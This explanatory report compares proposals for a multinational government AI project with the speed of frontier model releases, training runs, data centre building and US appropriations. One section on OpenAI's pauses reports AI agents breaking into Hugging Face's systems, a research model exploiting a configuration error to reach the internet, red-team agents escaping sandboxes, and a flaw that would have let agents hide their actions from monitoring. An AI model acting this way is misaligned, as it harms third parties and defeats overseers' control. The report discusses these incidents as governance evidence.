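# Frontier AI development cycles and intergovernmental decision cycles

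## What a joint AI project is and why its decision speed matters

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund and oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. No group of governments is publicly known to run one at the frontier. Researchers and policy institutes have published several designs, most of which are modeled on an older international venture: CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; Airbus, the European aircraft maker; or Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. All of the designs face the difficulty that companies replace their leading AI models within weeks or months, while governments acting together mostly decide through annual or multi-year budgets and councils that meet a few times a year.

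### Frontier models, training runs and compute

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Developers produce one through a training run, a continuous computation that takes weeks to months. During the run, chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so nobody can reliably reverse a release or theft of the weights.

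Compute means the chips used to train and operate AI models, and the data centres and power that run those chips. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2 four years earlier. He explains that regulators would rather look at what a model can do, but they count operations because they often learn what it can do only after training ends.

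Cost is the main reason for governments to pool money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million and projects $6.6 billion for 2028. For the leading cluster of chips, it gives $3 billion for 2025 and $20.6 billion for 2028. The memo extrapolates from past growth and warns that this method has significant limitations. Even so, a single purchase for a joint project could exceed what a ministry can normally commit without asking its parliament.

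Access to AI models is a second motive for governments outside the United States and China. In June 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

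### How an intergovernmental organization works

States create an intergovernmental organization by signing a founding treaty, which most of them then have to ratify at home. The treaty fixes the organization's purpose, powers and voting rules. A council with a seat for each member state sets the programme and approves the budget. An executive head, often called the director general, runs the staff and the daily work. The member states fund the organization through national contributions.

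*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the European Space Agency as a good example of this division of labour. The agency's Council oversees strategy, and its Director General has authority over operations. The plan points to CERN for its funding arrangement, in which members commit to financing the laboratory for at least seven years and can in theory withdraw after that.

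The division of powers between the council and the executive affects decision speed more than almost anything else in the treaty. A decision within the executive's powers takes only as long as the executive's own office needs. A council decision must also go through national capitals, because delegates generally vote on instructions from their governments.

### The proposals and their voting rules

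Forethought, a research organization, proposes the most specific voting rule in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Votes would be based on equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies among them would get no vote.

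Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Forethought counts decisions about alignment targets (the basic specification of how the model should behave), the release of model weights, and deployment as major. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just above two thirds, so if one founder dissented, the rest could need votes from later members. Shares held by companies carry no vote, which would make the threshold somewhat easier to reach.

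Forethought defends the American majority partly on grounds of speed. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), its introduction to this research, argues that giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day, would make the project easier to agree on and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. Members would not have to bargain over most decisions, but the US government would still need time to reach its own decisions and get money from Congress.

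The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix has a different rule. Major decisions need only two thirds of the vote share, with no separate count of founders, but more decisions count as major. The additions are the choice of the company that builds the AI, the transfer of intellectual property, the exclusion of would-be members, the judgment whether an outside country is in good standing, treaty amendments, and enforcement. The discrepancy is probably there only because Forethought published the note as work in progress. It still matters for speed, because enforcement against a state that has begun a forbidden training run is likely to be urgent and would need a supermajority under the draft treaty.

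Two technical safeguards in the proposal also work as decision rules. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. The note leaves open whether one government could use a switch alone. If it could, that government could stop the project's computers far more quickly than the founders could agree to start them.

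The Centre for Future Generations starts from European institutions instead. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a board with one political representative per member country and possibly a European Commission seat to break ties. Votes would be weighted partly by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The founders would set the exact threshold for strategic questions. The board would appoint and replace the executive director and approve significant steps in scaling up and distributing models. It would stay out of daily operations but receive quarterly reports on them from the leadership. Petropoulos and colleagues also want a plan that lists in advance the thresholds at which oversight must change and the measures to take at each, because they expect such changes to come under great pressure.

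The plan would set up the project as a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create for research and innovation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prefers this to a new treaty organization like CERN largely because a treaty organization would take too long to create. It cites EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, which was operational ten months after it was proposed. That is fast, but it only shows how long EuroHPC took to start legally. A footnote in the plan cites the European Court of Auditors, which found that in 2023, years after its founding, EuroHPC had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36, and was missing its target. A project with planned spending of €30–35 billion in three years, about €25 billion of it on data centres, could start on time and still lack the staff to prepare decisions.

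Abecassis and colleagues write for "bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI research, data and computing but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They call for rapid decision-making and deployment of resources, and for a structure in which member states provide oversight while appointed leaders have operational autonomy. They add in a note that their precedents, which include CERN, Airbus, Intelsat and the fusion project ITER, would need significant adaptation to reach the necessary speed. Their memo does not set a voting rule or list what the leaders could decide alone. These choices matter most for speed, and the memo leaves them to the founding members.

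Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, similar to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. He compares it with a purely private and a purely national project on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. He lists joint decision-making among the drawbacks for Washington.

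How much slow decisions would hurt the project depends on whether it has rivals. Under Forethought's design, members would ban frontier training outside the project, and outsiders who continued it would lose AI-related trade. If that held, the project could set its own pace and stop for months at a time, which Forethought considers one of the design's main attractions. A bridge-power project would not have this protection, because American and Chinese companies would keep releasing models whether or not its council had met. Abecassis and colleagues argue, however, that their partnership need not lead the field to be worth having, and that it could pursue reliability and guaranteed access instead of matching the companies' every release. A project with those aims could tolerate slower decisions on some matters, but it would still need to respond quickly to a security breach.

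### The case for investment in companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments should build a joint project. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors and governments around the world. Other countries would gain profit and influence by buying stock. He offers the model for comparison and does not claim high conviction in it.

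Much of his case rests on time, and he thinks the model compares best if AGI is near. Based on the history of international organizations, he thinks a capable new agency could take many years or decades to emerge. Governments could adopt his model immediately because companies, shareholders and corporate law already exist. He also argues that drafting and vetting rules takes too long for a technology that moves this fast. He compares this to a military campaign, where field commanders have to use their judgment as circumstances change and nobody could direct the fighting through regulatory codes. The faster AI develops, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the few people in charge.

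The argument is strong on founding a project and weaker on running it afterward. A company can order chips or halt a training run without convening ministers. But Bostrom says that effective government oversight may require unusually close ties between the company and the state, such as regular meetings with a dedicated task force, officials inside the company, or a standing oversight board. Any decision those officials must approve would again wait on a government, though only one rather than nine or thirty. His model reduces the wait mostly by removing other governments from the approval process and giving them shareholder votes instead.

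### Decision latency and the decision window

Governments set up a joint AI project once, but they then have to decide repeatedly about money, chips, training, release, security and membership. A project that took years to negotiate might still make these decisions quickly if it has an executive who can act in a day.

Decision latency is the time a body takes from learning of a need to putting its decision into effect. It is the sum of five parts:

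- **Notice:** news of the need travels from whoever has it first, say an engineer or a supplier, to the people who can put it on an agenda.
- **Prepare:** staff draft a paper, cost the options and consult the members.
- **Wait:** the paper is ready, but the body has not yet met.
- **Agree:** members negotiate until they have the required majority, which can take more than one meeting.
- **Carry out:** officials release the money, sign the contract or give the order.

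The decision window runs from when the need for a decision becomes known until deciding no longer helps. Latency starts at the same time as the window, so a decision is too slow when its latency exceeds its window.

Suppose a manufacturer offers a joint project a large batch of chips and holds the offer open for 45 days (all numbers here are invented). Notice takes 3 days and preparation takes 14. The council meets every three months, so the average wait is about 45 days. It agrees in one day, and the treasuries then need 21 days to release the funds. The latency is 3 + 14 + 45 + 1 + 21 = 84 days, so the offer lapses 39 days before the funds are available. If the members instead vote by correspondence within 10 days, replacing the wait and the meeting, the total drops to 48 days, which is still 3 days too long. The project gets the chips only if the members have also authorized the spending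 in advance, which cuts the release of funds to 5 days and the total to 32.

In practice, steps can overlap, since staff can draft while they wait for a meeting, and adding up the steps' durations then overstates the delay. Many windows have no fixed end, so a late order for a data centre may still be worth placing, at a higher price or for less benefit. The effect of a delay also depends on what happens in the meantime. If a training run continues unless the council stops it, a council that needs 84 days to decide in effect approves another 84 days of training. If the run cannot start without approval, the same delay takes time and money but allows no dangerous training.

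Governments could sometimes set the time available for a decision themselves. One note in Forethought's series suggests an international convention that would begin once AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and call other nations together to draft treaties. Forethought calls the idea potentially feasible if states can reach agreements quickly enough, though they have often taken years to negotiate treaties.

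Neither the proposals nor Bostrom's objection to them measures how long decisions take. Under the proposals, speed would come from a dominant member, a strong executive or a convenient legal form, while Bostrom infers slowness from the general history of international bodies. Evidence is needed on which decisions of a joint AI project would come too late, by how much, and which of the five steps would cause the delay.

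## How fast frontier models, training runs and data centres follow one another

A joint AI project would have to keep up with several processes that move at different speeds. Companies replace their leading models about every two months. A training run can last most of a year, and a large data centre usually takes one to three years to build. When something goes wrong during training, a company may want to stop the run within the hour.

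### How long a model stays in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a single statistical model to all the scores, which puts AI models from different years on a common scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

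Epoch counts a model as the leader from its release until a later release scores higher. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Much of this turnover was between OpenAI's own models. A later list from Epoch AI, using data from September 1, 2026, has 13 record-setting models from September 2024 onward. In seven of the 12 successions between them, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5.4 Pro overtook GPT-5.3 Codex after 28 days. The other five moved the lead from one company to another.

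The gains between successive leaders are also small. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points every seven weeks, while the uncertainty range for a recent leader such as GPT-5.5 Pro spans about six points. Epoch counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also refits the index as new results arrive, which can reorder models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the data behind the seven-week figure, but 0.8 points behind it in the September list. On the September scores, Claude Fable 5 had by then led for 84 days, well above the median.

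Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, so its score on any index of this kind may overstate what it can do. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared, and that competition has since become fiercer, with smaller and more frequent advances.

For a joint project, the pace of the whole field therefore matters more than which model is first in a given week. If the project matched the best model and then did not improve for a year, it would fall about 14 points behind, more than two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It would also compete with models whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A joint project more than four months behind the leaders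 would have to depend on the reliability and guaranteed access that Abecassis and colleagues suggest.

### Flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

The interval between one company's flagship models is a second measure, and it does not depend on small differences in test scores. The table follows OpenAI's main numbered models and Anthropic's largest models, first the Opus line and then Fable. It leaves out cheaper versions, "Pro" versions and the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. Most of the dates come from Epoch's September list. For OpenAI's latest releases, the sources are International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra and Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) for its successor. For Anthropic's, they are the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and its dated list, *Announcements*.

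| OpenAI | Days since previous | Anthropic | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1, November 13, 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.1, August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.4, March 5, 2026 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | 70 |
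| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9, 2026 | 77 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | 56 | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | 75 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | 84 |
| | | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | 69 |

Both companies average 67 days between models. Individual gaps range from 12 to 111 days, so an outside body could not plan its meetings around them. The average also depends on which models are counted. Including GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, would lower OpenAI's average to 58 days.

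A company can release a flagship model every two months even if its longest training runs take much longer, because it can do several runs at once and train existing models further. Release dates are therefore weak evidence of how long a joint project would need to produce its own model.

### How long a training run is worth continuing

Chips and training methods improve quickly, and a developer that starts a run today largely commits itself to today's versions of both. If it waits, it gets more out of each month of computing but has fewer months left before it needs the finished model. At some point the gain from waiting balances the loss.

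Epoch AI estimates how long a run should last given this trade-off. It assumes that algorithms improve enough each year for the same computation to achieve what about three times as much would have achieved a year earlier. A dollar also buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year. Together, these mean that each year of waiting makes a month of training about 4 times as productive (3 × 1.35 = 4.05).

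Suppose a developer needs a model in T years and starts the run after s years. If progress is smooth at a continuous rate g, the run achieves

(T − s) × e^(g × s)

where the first factor is the length of the run and the second is the improvement gained by waiting. The product is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, whatever the deadline. Here g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's median estimate. Epoch's confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain: the estimates range from 2 to 6 times a year.

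If a developer has a deadline two years away and starts a training run immediately, it gets 24 months of training at today's productivity. If it waits 15.4 months and then trains for 8.6, it gets the equivalent of about 52 months at today's productivity. If it waits 21 months and trains for only three, it gets the equivalent of about 35.

By the same calculation, if a council in this example approved the run three months after the best starting date, the project would lose only about 8% of the result, because it would start with better chips and algorithms. This assumes that the project has not yet bought its chips. If they are already installed, the project gains nothing from newer hardware by waiting, and expensive equipment sits idle.

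Epoch's model treats progress as smooth, but in practice it comes in jumps, when a manufacturer releases a new chip or researchers find a better method. Epoch does not expect this to change its conclusion substantially. The model also leaves out that developers can add newly bought chips during a run if they do the engineering work, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early.

Epoch finds from 38 large language models released after 2020 that training time at the frontier has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, it would reach the economic limit, beyond which developers no longer gain by extending a run, around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. To keep up that growth after the limit, developers will need more chips working at the same time, and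 therefore larger data centres or several connected ones.

### How long a chip design remains useful

Epoch AI measures the useful life of a chip design from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For recent designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median useful life is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5 years.

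This median comes from only five designs. Epoch left out any that developers had used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since they might use them again, so the sample could lean toward chips with shorter lives. Companies often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans look slightly longer than they were. Older designs lasted a median of 2.6 years, but Epoch considers them a poor guide to today's industry because developers now train many more frontier models on each design.

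Late approval uses up part of a chip's life at the frontier. If a project spends a year getting its members' consent to buy a newly released chip, then waits half a year for delivery, it has about 2.4 of the 3.9 years left. With a design at the short end of the range, it would have 0.8 years left, enough for one training run of the longest economical length. The chips would still be useful afterward for running models and for smaller experiments, but the project would need to buy new ones to stay at the frontier.

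The effect of a delay depends on how members word their approval. Approval for a particular chip loses value with every month of delay. If members instead approve a sum of money and leave the choice of chip to the staff, they still lose a year if the decision is a year late, but the purchase is not out of date. At the recent rate of improvement, the same sum buys about 35% more computing power after that year.

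### Building a data centre and connecting it to power

Epoch AI tracks large American AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, and it dates three milestones for each:

- **Construction start:** visible land clearing or building work.
- **First operation:** the first sign that the site is drawing power to run equipment. Epoch normally assumes this comes 150 days after a building gets its roof, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. It sets a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing.
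- **One gigawatt:** the first date at which the whole site's power capacity reaches a gigawatt, even if construction continues.

These dates are approximate because permits and clear images become available at irregular intervals, and because some companies call a data centre "operational" when it first draws power, while others wait until its computers are online.

The quickest large project on record is Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI finished in 122 days with more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls that astonishing and says a new data centre typically takes one to two years. Its example of a slow project is Meta's Hyperion site, with a capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts, which Meta expected in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the start. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty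 land to operation in under two years. However, a site may be counted as operating when only one building is running, and the rest of the campus may take several more years.

The campus at Abilene, Texas, is the most advanced site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), construction began in the second quarter of 2024. About two years later, in April 2026, four of eight buildings were operating at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts, with computing power equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch projected that the site would reach its full 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind during construction and moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then took 900 megawatts next door. A joint project that had promised an expansion to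 a host government would find it harder to switch sites.

The other Stargate sites are on slower schedules. Epoch projects finishing dates for five of them, all in the last quarter of 2028. Construction at those five began about three years earlier, between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

Getting power is often the slow step in building a data centre. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn natural gas in their own plants, which avoids the long queue for a grid connection. Epoch expects such choices to save time and raise costs. If developers will pay more to avoid the queue, the wait must be long enough to delay otherwise finished buildings. Building a power plant also takes years. The largest American plants have historically taken two to six years, and Epoch estimates two to three for AI projects, assuming that strong demand will remove some of the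 obstacles.

Generating capacity limits where a joint project could be built outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would take up about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. These countries could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites, so power need not rule out a first campus, but the partners would have to decide early which grid could supply it.

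Lead times also grow with the size of the investment. Epoch estimates that renting chips for less than $30 million involves almost no wait, while buying them for up to $1 billion takes about half a year. A data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three. If demand required a new chip factory, the wait would be four to five years. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, but says the true effect could be considerably smaller.

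These estimates leave members of the proposed joint projects little time to deliberate. A project would have had to begin in 2025 or 2026 to have the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues forecast for 2028. Petropoulos and colleagues allow three years for their data centres. If construction takes two to three years, the members have at most one year to agree on sites, contracts and power.

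The largest sites would also keep growing while members built theirs. According to Epoch's overview of data centres, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a site that matches the record when it is approved and opens two years later would have about a fifth of the record capacity by then. A project could save some time by applying for permits before it has funding, as Epoch suggests. Members could agree on that step much earlier than on the full budget, since it commits them to little.

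### How quickly OpenAI stopped and restarted training

Building takes years, but a company can halt its own work quickly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The procedure should take about an hour from detection to pause and does not require a board meeting.

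OpenAI described this procedure in August 2026, after AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives July 20, a week after the attack ended, as the date OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule for stopping within the hour only helps once monitoring has detected the problem.

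On August 7 OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this finding and the Hugging Face incident as the company's reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on September 3.

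The release of Astra began 27 days after the finding about it. A council that meets every three months would probably not have met in that time.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new safeguards to increase the computation needed for parts of training by 20% on average. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier cluster, though OpenAI has not published the full amount.

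In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming.

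OpenAI kept releasing products during the 11-day pause. It lists release dates of September 22 for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and September 29 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, but released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after training resumed. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart, close to the company's average interval, so the pause is hard to detect from the release calendar.

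OpenAI could restart so quickly partly because it judged its own repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce the restart until October 23, more than three weeks afterward. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had said that a pilot review earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a joint project required outside verification before each restart, its pauses would last longer than OpenAI's, but its members would have better grounds for confidence when training resumed.

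### The timescales in order

| Process | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing an activity after a critical security alert | About an hour | OpenAI's stated procedure |
| Pause in training, September 2026 | 11 days | One case at OpenAI |
| Pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks | One case at OpenAI |
| Lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 7 weeks (median) | 17 models, many separated by small margins |
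| Interval between a company's flagship models | 67 days (average) | 15 intervals at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Lag of the best downloadable models | About 4 months | Average since January 2026 |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year | Epoch's estimate |
| Longest economical training run | 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2) | Model of progress in chips and algorithms |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years (fastest: 122 days) | Epoch's estimate and the Colossus case |
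| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch's estimate; some sites take longer |
| Frontier life of a chip design | 3.9 years (2.3 to 4.5) | Five recent designs |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Epoch's estimate |

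## US annual appropriations and multiyear international commitments

Under Forethought's design, the United States would hold 52% of a joint AI project. If members paid in proportion to their shares, Congress would supply more than half of the money. Congress funds most federal agencies one year at a time, and the agencies start planning for each year about 18 months before it begins. Even if a treaty committed the United States to contribute for decades, Congress would still decide every year how much to pay.

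### From agency planning to the release of funds

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its number from the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2028 begins on October 1, 2027. The Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation, a law that lets agencies spend a given amount for a given purpose. Congress is supposed to pass 12 regular appropriations bills before each fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan analysis for Congress, describes most of the steps in *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025):

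1. In spring, about 18 months before the fiscal year, agencies begin planning. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, usually sends them guidance and deadlines.
2. In September, 13 months before the fiscal year, agencies send OMB their requests. OMB's examiners review these, and its director and the President make the final decisions.
3. OMB tells each agency what amount it has approved, a step that officials call passback. An agency that disagrees can appeal, in some cases to the President, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget*.
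4. By the first Monday in February, eight months before the fiscal year, the President sends Congress a budget for the whole government. Congress does not have to follow it.
5. Officials defend their requests at hearings, and the appropriations committees draft the bills. The House and the Senate must then pass each bill in the same form.
6. After the President signs a bill, OMB divides the money by period, programme or project, which officials call apportionment. Agencies can then sign contracts, and they pay as the work is done.

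These dates often slip. The President sent his fiscal 2027 request on April 3, 2026, two months late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). In March, an unofficial House schedule called for the committee to finish its drafts by mid-June, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). By November 30, two months into the fiscal year, the House had passed three of the 12 bills and the Senate none, according to International Business Times' *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

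Agencies also work on three budgets at once. In the spring of 2026, they were spending their 2026 money, explaining their 2027 requests to Congress and starting on their 2028 budgets. The Department of Education's *Budget Process* says that agencies therefore prepare each budget with "a great deal of uncertainty". For a joint AI project, they would have to estimate the number and price of the chips it would need 18 to 30 months later.

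### Continuing resolutions

When the regular appropriations bills are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies, usually at the previous year's rate. Without one, agencies generally have to shut down the work that has lost its funding.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), an agency under a continuing resolution gets the amount it had for the previous year, multiplied by the fraction of the year that the resolution covers. The resolution for the start of fiscal 2027 covers 72 days, so an agency that had $500 million for fiscal 2026 gets about $99 million for that period (500 × 72/365).

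Agencies generally cannot use money from a continuing resolution for a new start, meaning an activity that had no funding in the previous year. Congress can write exceptions into the resolution, known as anomalies, that give an account more money, fund it for longer, or permit an otherwise prohibited purpose. Agencies can also sometimes begin new work with money from earlier years, if Congress made it available for more than one year.

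A continuing resolution would also cause difficulties for an existing project that was growing fast. Forecasts by Abecassis and colleagues imply that the cost of the leading chip cluster nearly doubles every year. If a joint AI project's budget grew at that pace, funding at last year's rate would cover about half of its planned spending. Congress might treat more chips for an existing data centre as the same activity, but a second site would probably count as a new start.

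Congress usually passes appropriations late. It passed at least one continuing resolution in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, and 207 in total. The last year without one was fiscal 1997. From fiscal 1998 to 2025, temporary funding lasted 118 days on average, or until January 26, and ranged from 21 to 216 days.

A new project can wait longer than this average. In four of those 28 years, Congress ended the temporary funding with another continuing resolution, which covered the rest of the fiscal year and kept many programmes near their earlier funding levels. For those years, the 118-day average includes only the time before the full-year resolution.

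Existing services are usually affected less. In *Federal Budget* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined three programmes: rural rental assistance, grants to predominantly Black colleges, and help with home energy bills. Officials reported slower hiring, more paperwork and uncertainty about their final funding, but all three programmes kept running without major disruption. The energy programme could get permission to give its grantees 90% of the previous year's funding at the start of the fiscal year.

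GAO chose programmes that provide benefits and services to people on low incomes and rely mostly on one-year appropriations. These programmes do much the same work every year, so funding at the previous year's rate suits them. Their experience suggests that a joint AI project could keep its staff and run its existing computers under a continuing resolution. It is much weaker evidence that the project could sign a large new contract for chips.

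### Shutdowns and stopgaps since October 2025

Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. According to NPR's *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms* (2026), Democrats withheld their votes to press Republicans to extend health insurance subsidies. Boudreaux (2025) reported in *Congress leaves for holidays after zero progress on federal funding* that nine of the 12 appropriations bills were still unfinished in late December. NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* lists two more lapses: a four-day partial shutdown that ended on February 3, 2026, and a 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security from February 14 to April 30.

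For fiscal 2027, Congress agreed on a continuing resolution a month before the deadline. The House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, 2026, and President Trump signed it the next day. It funds agencies at current levels, with a few exceptions, through December 11.

In late November, the White House sent Congress a list of exceptions for a further resolution, which could run through March 31, 2027. The main items include $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis programme and over $20 billion for submarines, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

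On December 2, negotiators were focused on a temporary funding resolution into late March but had not reached a deal, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran*. They disagreed mainly about limits on US military action against Iran. The chairman of the House Appropriations Committee still wanted a package that ran to the end of the fiscal year. If temporary funding continues through March 31, it will have lasted 182 days, longer than in all but two of the 28 years used to calculate the 118-day average.

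Funding for new AI work is among the appropriations Congress has not finished. The President asked Congress to move $1.2 billion from the Department of Energy's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum technology. The House's draft bill gave the new office nothing but gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. If the United States based its part of a joint AI project in a new office, that part could go unfunded in the same way, even if Congress supported the research.

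### US contributions to ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how annual appropriations affect a long-running international project. The project's members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the founding agreement in November 2006, and it took effect on October 24, 2007, with a 35-year term.

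The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) covers the components, staff and cash that members must contribute over the life of the project. Members set their shares in separate cost documents and can change them only by unanimous decision of the council. The council normally meets twice a year and adopts an annual budget, by weighted vote if members cannot agree. The other members could therefore, in principle, outvote the United States on a year's budget, but they could not make Congress appropriate the US share.

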